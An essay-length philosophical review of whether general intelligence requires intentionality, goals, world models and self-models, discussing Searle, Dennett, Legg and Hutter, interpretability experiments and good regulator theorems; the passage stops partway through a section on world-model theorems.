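# Does general intelligence require intentionality, goals, and models of other agents and of oneself?

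## The claim, and what "general" and "necessary" mean in it

General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, to a high standard. Humans have it, at least roughly, and several companies are trying to build machines that do too, called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people assume that anything so capable would have to resemble a mind with purposes. Its internal states would be about things in the world, it would hold goals and derive further goals from them, and it would have models of its surroundings, other agents and itself. Some researchers call these features necessary, meaning that no system could be generally intelligent without them. If they are right, nobody can build a highly capable machine that only answers questions and pursues no goals, though it may be possible if they are wrong.

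The clearest published version of the claim is in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents* (Kugele and Franklin, 2020), which argues that the three properties in its title are necessary for general intelligence.

Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent in 1997 as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. To have an agenda, a system needs preferences among states of the environment and some mechanism for picking actions that tend to bring about the preferred ones. This requirement is easy to meet. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, meets it even if the program has only picked up rewarded habits and never rates a situation as good or bad. A program that acts at random does not meet it, and neither does an animal whose behaviour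 a parasite has taken over.

A cognitive agent's actions depend partly on processes that are decoupled from its immediate inputs and outputs, such as planning, remembering and imagining. By this definition, a thermostat is not a cognitive agent, but IBM's Watson is. Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. An intentional agent can connect its internal representations to the things they stand for. "Intentional" here has the philosophical sense of being about something, not the everyday sense of acting on purpose. Kugele and Franklin say that BERT, a 2018 language model that learned from text alone, is not intentional.

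### From impaired to impossible

Kugele and Franklin pair each property with a list of disorders. People with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, fail to stay focused on a task, or make involuntary movements, as in Tourette's syndrome. Those with reduced cognitive abilities seem short-sighted, impulsive, irrational or unimaginative. Reduced intentionality goes with disorientation, delusion, psychosis, and agnosia, the inability to recognise objects. They conclude from each list that, because a shortage of the property does harm, its complete absence is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence". This is much stronger than their claim at the start of the same part of the paper that general intelligence "likely requires" some degree of all three.

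The step from "impaired" to "impossible" doesn't work. A disorder is not a loss of general intelligence. People with Tourette's syndrome pass exams, hold jobs and play chess. If Tourette's does reduce autonomy, it does so without reducing general intelligence, which counts against the argument. The pairings are also weakly supported, since Kugele and Franklin introduce each of them with "we believe" and cite no clinical study.

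Even if losing some property did wreck a person's general abilities, that would only show that a brain that developed with the property had come to rely on it. A petrol car will barely move if its gear-changing parts are removed, but most electric cars are built without any. Showing that all possible systems need the property would require evidence about systems that never had it, which patients can't provide.

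*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the same step more cautiously. It starts from the observation that an extreme deficiency in one human ability typically impairs the whole person, and extends that principle to machines. Existing machines fit the principle badly. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two of OpenAI's language models on ten areas of human ability, each worth 10 points out of 100. One of them, GPT-5, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A student who could store nothing new would never have learned the mathematics, but GPT-5 had learned it during a separate training phase, which ended before anyone tested the model.

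Whether a system with that profile is generally intelligent depends on what "general" means, so the dispute about missing ingredients has already become a dispute about that word. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that any system unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57 points out of 100.

### Six claims in one

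Before turning to that word, it helps to take the necessity claim apart, because it bundles several claims that could have different fates:

- **Aboutness.** The system's states are about things (intentionality).
- **Goal-maintenance.** The system keeps a goal in control of its behaviour over time, despite distraction and intermediate steps.
- **Instrumental goals.** It takes up goals because they help to achieve another goal, as a traveller takes up the goal of finding a passport.
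- **A world model.** It contains information that suffices to predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions.
- **A model of others.** It predicts other agents by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
- **A self-model.** It has, and uses, information about its own states, abilities, situation or future behaviour.

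Kugele and Franklin's term "autonomous" covers maintaining goals and perhaps instrumental goals, and their term "cognitive" covers most of what people mean by a world model. They count introspection as a cognitive process but give no separate argument for it, and they give no argument for modelling other agents.

Simple machines can have some of these ingredients without others. A thermostat holds a set temperature without any model of the house, and a weather-forecasting program has a detailed model of the atmosphere but no goal. Neither is generally intelligent, so they don't refute the claim, but they do show that an argument for one ingredient is not automatically an argument for another. For example, a proof that capable systems need world models would not show that they need theory of mind.

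### What counts as general

The best-known formal definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as the view that an agent is more intelligent the better it achieves goals across many different environments, and then expressed this mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the coins land, and keeps them if the guess was right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices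 the bias after some rounds and changes the guess.

The measure adds up an agent's results over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally it is any rule that takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
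- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

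Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low Υ because it excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and fails in all the simple environments. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off gets a higher score. Nobody can calculate an exact Υ, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition rather than a usable test.

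Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The dispute matters little here, because the formula includes an agent collecting rewards whatever the weights are.

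Legg and Hutter openly assume here that intelligence involves goals. They grant that something could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, but set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

But this premise assumes less than it appears to. An agent, in ordinary usage, is a system that selects actions for their effects on its environment. Legg and Hutter's π doesn't have to do this, and can even be a program that prints the digits of a mathematical constant. The goal is in the environment, which supplies the rewards, and the formula doesn't specify whether anything inside a high-scoring agent deserves to be called a goal. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. A high Υ is therefore far from enough to show that a system has an agenda in Kugele and Franklin's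 sense.

Predictors, in contrast to agents, are systems that output probabilities or answers and that nobody trained or built to bring about outcomes. The coin game is really a prediction task, because the guess doesn't affect the coins. Legg and Hutter discuss an intelligence test made up entirely of such tasks, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, in which the test-taker continues sequences like a, d, g, j (the answer is m). They object that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and want environments that respond to what the agent does. That preference is reasonable, but testing only in such environments puts predictors at a disadvantage.

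François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed a different measure in 2019. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his view of general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how little experience a system needs to become competent at something new. This summary doesn't mention goals, other agents or the self. Each task still needs a standard of success, but the person who sets the task can supply it.

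A third approach lists abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. Under reasoning, they include planning, worth 1 point in 100, and theory of mind, worth 2. In a typical theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the model must say whether she is likely to know. GPT-5 got full marks for both abilities and its predecessor GPT-4 got none. The list omits metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The nearest thing is a score for not making up facts, which they classify as part of memory.

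A score of 100 means AGI, so this definition technically requires theory of mind. Yet a system without any would lose only 2 points, which hardly fits the idea that general intelligence is impossible without it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this type also leave out autonomous agency and don't state whether performing when prompted is enough, which is what decides whether a predictor could qualify.

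*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), written at Google DeepMind by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, has a longer list. Its ten faculties include metacognition and social cognition by name. Theory of mind comes under social cognition, setting and maintaining goals comes under "executive functions" with planning, and breaking a problem into sub-goals comes under problem solving. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on each faculty and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The comparison below covers these definitions and one by the philosopher Coelho Mollo, who in *Intelligent Behaviour* calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, adaptive and goal-directed.

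| Definition | Goals | Other agents | Oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, as rewards from the environment | Only where an environment contains some | No |
| Chollet, in Bakshi's summary | No | No | No |
| Coelho Mollo | Yes, as a feature of behaviour | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Planning towards a given goal | Theory of mind | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Setting and maintaining goals, planning, sub-goals | Theory of mind | Metacognition |

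Goals appear in most of the rows, and the self in only one. Defining intelligence in terms of goals doesn't make instrumental goals necessary. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but separates "solving" from "planning", which means splitting a goal into sub-goals. He holds that excellent solving alone can be enough for some goals and some systems.

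### Three kinds of necessity

An ingredient is necessary by definition if the chosen definition of intelligence already includes it. For example, an early book on AGI, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". A self-model is necessary under that definition, but this follows from the wording rather than from any evidence about machines.

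An ingredient is provably necessary if a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that any system that performs well enough has it. Legg and Hutter describe a toy environment in which the proof is short. In every cycle the agent sees a blank screen and chooses "up" or "down", and it earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. Because the screen never changes, an agent that uses only the screen picks "up" with the same probability p each time. Two successive picks then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Any agent that can expect more than half of the available reward must therefore remember something, either its last action or at least a count of the cycles. This result depends on the screen being blank, since an agent with no memory could do perfectly well if the screen displayed its last action.

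In another of Legg and Hutter's toy environments, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Once at the top, it slides down and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that cycle. An agent with the single built-in rule "always climb" collects the maximum reward with no foresight, although Legg and Hutter use the example to illustrate why an agent must plan ahead. One environment can therefore force a behaviour without forcing the agent to have anything internal, such as a plan or a model, that produces it. To show that an agent must have such a thing, a theorem has to cover so many environments or tasks that no fixed rule could handle them all.

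An ingredient is necessary in practice if a system could do without it in principle, but not with realistic data, computing power, training methods or competition. The standard illustration is a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that converses sensibly by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter grant that such a machine is logically possible, and Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule it out. A rough calculation supports him. There are 27^100, or about 10^143, strings of 100 letters and spaces, and the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. So a real machine has to work out its replies from something much more compact than a table. Competition can also make an ingredient necessary in practice, as it would with goals if systems without them were possible but always lost to systems with them.

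Kugele and Franklin have some arguments besides the disorders, and these fall under different kinds. For autonomy they appeal to Franklin's earlier definition of minds as control structures for autonomous agents, which is necessity by definition. Their case for intentionality rests on the difference between a tool, oblivious to what its work means, and a machine that comprehends. Anyone willing to call a sufficiently able tool generally intelligent can shrug this off, so it too is largely a choice of words. Only for cognition do they give a practical reason: agents that merely react to the present stimulus are unlikely to scale up to many complex problems in open-ended environments. That seems to me the best argument in the paper, and

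 the only one that an experiment could overturn.

### One example, and where the system ends

Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. With one example, no side can tell what general intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Chess shows the risk of confusing the two, because it once looked like a showcase of human thought but, as Legg and Hutter note, computers came to play it well largely through brute-force search. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial systems.

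Bakshi acknowledges the problem ("N equals 1") and proposes a filter. He counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains, and only if at least two independent research traditions support it. But applying the filter requires knowing what a system without the property could do, and a single example can't provide that knowledge. The traditions help less than one would hope, because three of his four (anthropology, law and economics) study the same species.

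Coelho Mollo's remedy is to characterise intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids privileging any species or mechanism from the start. This removes one bias, though his characterisation still includes goal-directedness. Tests on AI systems could add new cases, but good tests are scarcest for the abilities this debate is about. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post announcing a competition to design such tests, lists the five abilities where the evaluation gap is largest, including metacognition, executive functions and social cognition.

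Another difficulty with AI systems is deciding what counts as the system. A typical product consists of a trained model and a scaffold, the program around the model that stores goals, calls tools and feeds results back to the model. If the model only predicts text and retains nothing between calls, the scaffold can write "book the flight" into a file and put that line at the top of every prompt until the ticket arrives an hour later. The model and scaffold together have then maintained a goal for an hour, though the model alone never held one for longer than a single reply.

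Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for a bare model would be a poor guide to the product people use. They acknowledge that a model's intelligence then depends on the program around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history quiz with web access tests searching rather than memory. Reynolds is more critical of such aids, writing that current models use huge context windows (the text a model can take in at once) or external retrieval to "fake persistence". The same product could fail on memory by his standard and pass by theirs.

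The necessity claim is ambiguous in the same way. "General intelligence requires goal-maintenance" could be true of whole systems but false of the models inside them. The required goal might then be a line in a text file, which anyone with access can read, change or delete. A goal that training has spread across billions of parameters in a model is harder to read, change or delete.

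## Intentionality: must an intelligent system's states be about anything?

If a scaffold keeps the line "book the flight" in a file, that line is about a flight, at least for the person who asked for one. Whether anything in the machine is about a flight in its own right is a question of intentionality, the property of being about something. Intentionality covers much more than acting on purpose. A belief that it rained last week is about the rain, even though the believer isn't trying to do anything about it. An intention to catch a train is about the train, so intentions are one kind of intentional state among many, while a vague anxiety with no object isn't intentional.

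A system could therefore have states about the weather or flights without wanting anything. How demanding a requirement intentionality would be depends on what makes a state about something, and philosophers have given very different answers to that question.

### The Chinese room

The words in a book are about things only because people write and read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the original intentionality of a person's thoughts, which are about things without anyone having to interpret them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have comes from the people who program and use it.

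Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that the man hadn't eaten the hamburger, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, and people outside pass him Chinese stories and questions. He has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes, and he gets so good at following them that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still has no idea that the stories are about hamburgers. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for intentionality.

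A popular reply is that the man is only a component, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. Others reply that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and legs. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. He still thinks a machine can have intentionality, since he counts brains as machines. In his view, intentionality depends on the physical powers of brains, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. He considers it an open empirical question whether other materials have those powers.

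Philosophers still argue about whether Searle is right. If he is, the claim that general intelligence requires intentionality is hard to defend, because his example starts from answers as good as a native speaker's. He accepts this, writing that a system could have human capacities "in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and gives his desk adding machine as an example. The argument isn't limited to sums or Chinese, since the rules could cover any task with inputs and outputs. Kugele and Franklin cite Searle when they introduce intentionality, but on his account a machine without it could do everything a generally intelligent one does, so they could call that machine unintelligent only by defining intelligence to include intentionality.

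The weak point in Searle's argument is his unsupported assumption that rules for every possible story exist. Schank's program needed stored data on restaurants, and Searle's rules would need stored data on nearly everything. On some other accounts of aboutness, the program's stored data could themselves be about restaurants.

### The dictionary and the verdict on BERT

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the same worry into a problem engineers could work on. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to, such as horses. An adult might still manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but only by relying on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer that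 only handles symbols is in the same position as someone trying to do so.

His solution is to connect basic words to the senses. To tell one horse from another, a machine would need internal copies of what its sensors receive, such as the shapes horses cast on a retina. To recognise horses as horses, it would also need detectors, mostly learned, for the features that separate them from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever sets off the horse detector, and other words can be defined using it. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes will recognise the first zebra they meet if they have been told that a zebra looks like a striped horse.

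Whether general intelligence requires internal states that detect differences in the world depends on the tasks. A machine cannot sort horses from mules by sight unless something inside it responds to the difference, so a test that involves looking at things requires such detectors. It is much less clear that a test made up of written questions requires them.

Kugele and Franklin apply the dictionary argument to BERT, which learned from more than 3 billion words and was then trained further for 11 language tasks. It outperformed human experts on some of them. Kugele and Franklin ask whether BERT knew what its sentences meant and answer "Absolutely not", because it had learned only regularities among words. They argue that to know what the sentences meant, it would also have needed images, sounds or other experience of the world to go with at least some of the words.

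OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on images as well as text, and commercial chatbots now routinely accept pictures. By Kugele and Franklin's test, such models have what BERT lacked.

Pictures probably couldn't make so much difference, though, because a model receives a picture as an array of numbers, just as it does a text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings would have rich links between the word "dog" and the sight of dogs, but it would still only be predicting the next stretch of a recording. Linking one internal state to another doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs. This is close to Searle's answer about the robot, although Coelho Mollo and Millière think that machines can solve the problem. *On the Semantics of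 Large Language Models* (2025) similarly cautions that a multimodal model has only "mediated access" to the world. But people see horses only by way of light on their retinas, so mediation alone can't prevent a machine's states from being about the world.

Text-only models raise a harder problem for the verdict. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. They predicted that the octopus would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. If a model can answer without any connection to coconuts, then intentionality is unnecessary for this kind of task. If text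 can supply the connection, then learning from text alone isn't what disqualified BERT.

Text alone does seem to teach a model a good deal about colour and direction. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the text-only model GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well. It also learned to use words like "left" and "north" correctly in small grids drawn with text characters, even after the experimenters rotated the grids. Smaller models could not generalise in this way. These domains are narrow, but the results suggest that BERT, a far smaller model than GPT-3, may have deserved its verdict because of its size rather than because it was trained without pictures.

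### The chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how an opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. The opponent could trace the energy through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, but this would be hopelessly laborious, though possible in principle. An opponent who knew the program could take the design stance and follow its instructions step by step, assuming that every part works as designed. The best chess programs had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has information about the position and the goal of winning, working out the most rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

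He calls anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system. He considers it misplaced to ask whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls the things ascribed to it. An opponent who refuses to think of the computer in these terms will lose to it.

On this account, intentionality requires no particular kind of internal state, and the claim that general intelligence requires intentionality is almost automatically true. If a system does well at a very wide range of tasks, people can predict much of what it does by asking what would work well, given the task and the available information. Even Block's gigantic table of replies would count as having intentionality. Understood this way, the claim doesn't help an engineer decide what to build in or leave out.

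Searle objects that this kind of talk puts minds everywhere, citing the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Dennett can partly reply that the intentional stance is useful when the other stances are impractical, and anyone can predict a thermostat from its design. But then whether something is an intentional system depends partly on who is predicting it. An engineer with enough time and computing power could predict the chess computer from its design, as the rest of us do with a thermostat, without any change in the computer.

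### Information and function

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan wanted to explain how a system's states can be about things even when no one is interpreting or predicting the system. Dretske began with information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and some cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges because they become active when an edge comes into view. But carrying information isn't enough to make something a thought, since smoke isn't a thought about fire and can't be mistaken about it.

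Millikan's answer appeals to function. Natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, if selection kept certain visual cells because they responded to edges, then their function is to detect edges, and a cell that fires when no edge is there misrepresents the scene. Theories of this type are called teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that most philosophers of cognitive science now accept some mixture of the information and function accounts: a state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and selection or learning gave the state the function of carrying it.

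Training can do the selecting in a machine. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models qualify on text alone, particularly those that developers have adjusted using people's judgements of their answers. Most of the training rewards only predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, but a state that tracks where Paris is could survive training because it improves those predictions. Natural selection likewise rewards only reproduction, yet brain cells detect edges because detecting edges helped animals to survive and reproduce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are therefore too quick to infer that if a model has any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters here is a direct link to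 things in the world, but maintains that the problem of how vectors get one remains unsolved.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without that link. They could be just as successful without the history. Suppose lightning assembled an exact duplicate of a trained model by chance, as the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined it duplicating a man in a swamp. The duplicate would give the same answers as the original, but nothing would have selected its states for any job, so on a strictly historical theory they would not be about anything.

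If we set aside the history of a system's states, aboutness consists of having states that track things in the world and guide behaviour accordingly. Aboutness in this sense affects performance, because if the state that tracks Paris's location is wrong, the answers that rely on it will be wrong too. The claim that general intelligence requires intentionality is then substantive, and experiments can at least test whether capable systems have such states.

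### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

We can test whether a state inside a model is about something by changing the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the supposed content predicts. Finding information in the state isn't enough, because the model may never use it.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. They then trained a second network, a "probe", to work out from the model's internal activity which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When they altered that activity mid-game so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have been repeating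 games it had memorised.

A similar experiment from 2025 used a commercial model and questions about real places instead of a board game. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found activity corresponding to Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". With the activity for the Byzantine Empire, it became "Constantinople". We would expect these results if this activity stands for a place and the model uses it to look up the capital.

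Anthropic was studying its own model, and its researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the result fits the conclusion of *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) that language models rely partly on representations of the sort found in biological cognition, not only on memorisation and table look-up.

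### Do language models refer to things, or believe them?

A model could have such states without meaning anything by its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions give words their meaning on each occasion, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. They think most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone else in the example took her to mean the equipment. What "bat" meant must therefore have depended on what she had in mind.

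Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against machines rests on doubtful claims about how models work. They maintain that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true when the model first looks the word up, but Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how models then represent words according to context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a New Yorker gives directions from Jackson Heights by recalling facts about the subway, whereas a model has no memories of the place, only of which tokens tend to occur together. That is hard to reconcile with the Dallas experiment, where replacing the model's internal representation of one place with that of another changed its answer to the matching capital.

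Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about intentions doesn't depend on those details, and the two sides are more evenly matched on it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a speaker needs very little to refer to something. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models get their words from the same people, so they may be able to refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't talking about the emperor, so borrowing a name must require an intention to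 use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention need only be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds their account incomplete because it connects a model's words to earlier human uses but doesn't explain how the model's internal vectors are about anything.

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question, and the scaffold around the model matters here too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations and plans as English sentences. It concludes that these systems can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories. The stored sentences can be true or false, and the system's designers intend them to guide action much as beliefs and desires do in people. *Anthropomorphism in the age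 of Large Language Models* (2026) disagrees, finding no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality. It considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument, based on Millikan's theory, that a model's words are about things. It replies that even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model has mental states.

The sceptics' position counts against the claim that general intelligence requires intentionality. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that the two of them consider meaningless. If a system can solve unfamiliar problems using words that mean nothing, then solving those problems doesn't require meaning in their sense.

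States that track things and guide behaviour are harder to do without. A table with a reply for every possible list of Othello moves would, like Block's table, be far too big to build. A system that first works out the position needs far less storage, and it can also handle games that nobody has played before. So this tracking kind of aboutness seems necessary in practice, and for some kinds of agent, theorems show that good enough performance requires a world model.

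## Modelling the environment: what has been proved

Roboticists long disagreed about whether a robot needs a model of its surroundings. In the traditional design, the robot built an internal description of the room, with an entry for every object, and used it to plan before moving. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, dropped the central description and built robots from simple units that ran in parallel. Each unit connected sensing directly to action and interacted little with the others. One unit might steer the robot away from nearby objects while another kept it wandering. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

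Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment doesn't have to remember or predict what it would see. Critics thought he rejected representation altogether, but he denied this in a later reply quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020). He had rejected traditional representation schemes and any explicit representation of goals, but he allowed "partial models of the world".

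The office robots and the agent on the playground slide, which follows the single rule "always climb", show that some useful behaviour needs little or no model. But wandering around an office is a narrow skill, and an agent might need a model to handle a wider range of tasks.

### The good regulator theorem

Two decades before Brooks's paper, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that models are necessary. They defined a regulator as anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Their examples include an airport control tower, a hunter adjusting his aim to a passing pheasant, and a cow that generates extra heat when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more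 spread out.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcomes less spread out by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common, so it isn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, always taking one of them would work equally well and be simpler. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because a fixed rule connects the system's states to the regulator's actions.

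This is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fixed rule could prescribe the same action in every state. A dam keeper who always leaves the gates open keeps the reservoir at the same level, empty, whatever the rainfall. By Conant and Ashby's definitions, the keeper is an optimal regulator and also a model of the river. The example also shows that an outcome can have low entropy without being good.

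Even on its own terms, the theorem doesn't support the paper's title. Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators are just as successful without being models, and set them aside as "unnecessarily complex". In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one. He argues the same about a related principle in control theory.

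### Two repairs

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) found another fault in the theorem's proof. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a device that just copies its input to its output would count as a model. He then added conditions under which an optimal regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model.

His set-up resembles a game in which a surveyor examines a field in the morning and keeps some notes. In the evening someone chooses one of many possible bets about the field, and the surveyor has to bet using only the notes and the terms of the bet. If two sets of morning observations justify different beliefs about the field, some possible bet has a different best choice in each case, so the notes must differ. Otherwise the same bets are best in both cases, and the notes can be the same. The shortest notes that always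 allow the best choice therefore record exactly what the surveyor ought to believe about the field.

The argument needs four conditions: the regulator makes optimal decisions, information arrives in at least two stages, storage is penalised enough that the regulator keeps only the information it needs, and the later information can pick out enough different tasks that every difference in belief matters to at least one of them. The last condition is close to what people mean by generality. It also explains why the office robots could manage without a map, since they were not going to be given an unexpected new kind of task. The first and third conditions are much less realistic, because real systems make mistakes and store a lot of information they don't need.

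Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead assume almost nothing in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable range forever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, much as in Dennett's intentional stance, and they may be trivial. For example, the observer can assign only a single, unchanging belief to a device with one internal state. Because the theorem allows such beliefs, it covers Brooks-style robots but can't show that they contain anything worth calling a world model.

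### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from competence at a wide range of goals. They used a demanding definition of a world model, which has to give the probabilities of what happens next after each possible action, to within a known error. Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term has become loose, because people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict the effects of actions, and some would even apply it to any rule for choosing actions.

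Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each possible next state s′, regardless of earlier events. They also assume that the agent sees the current state, that it doesn't choose at random, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes many real situations, because some actions can't be undone. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff usually can't get back to the top.

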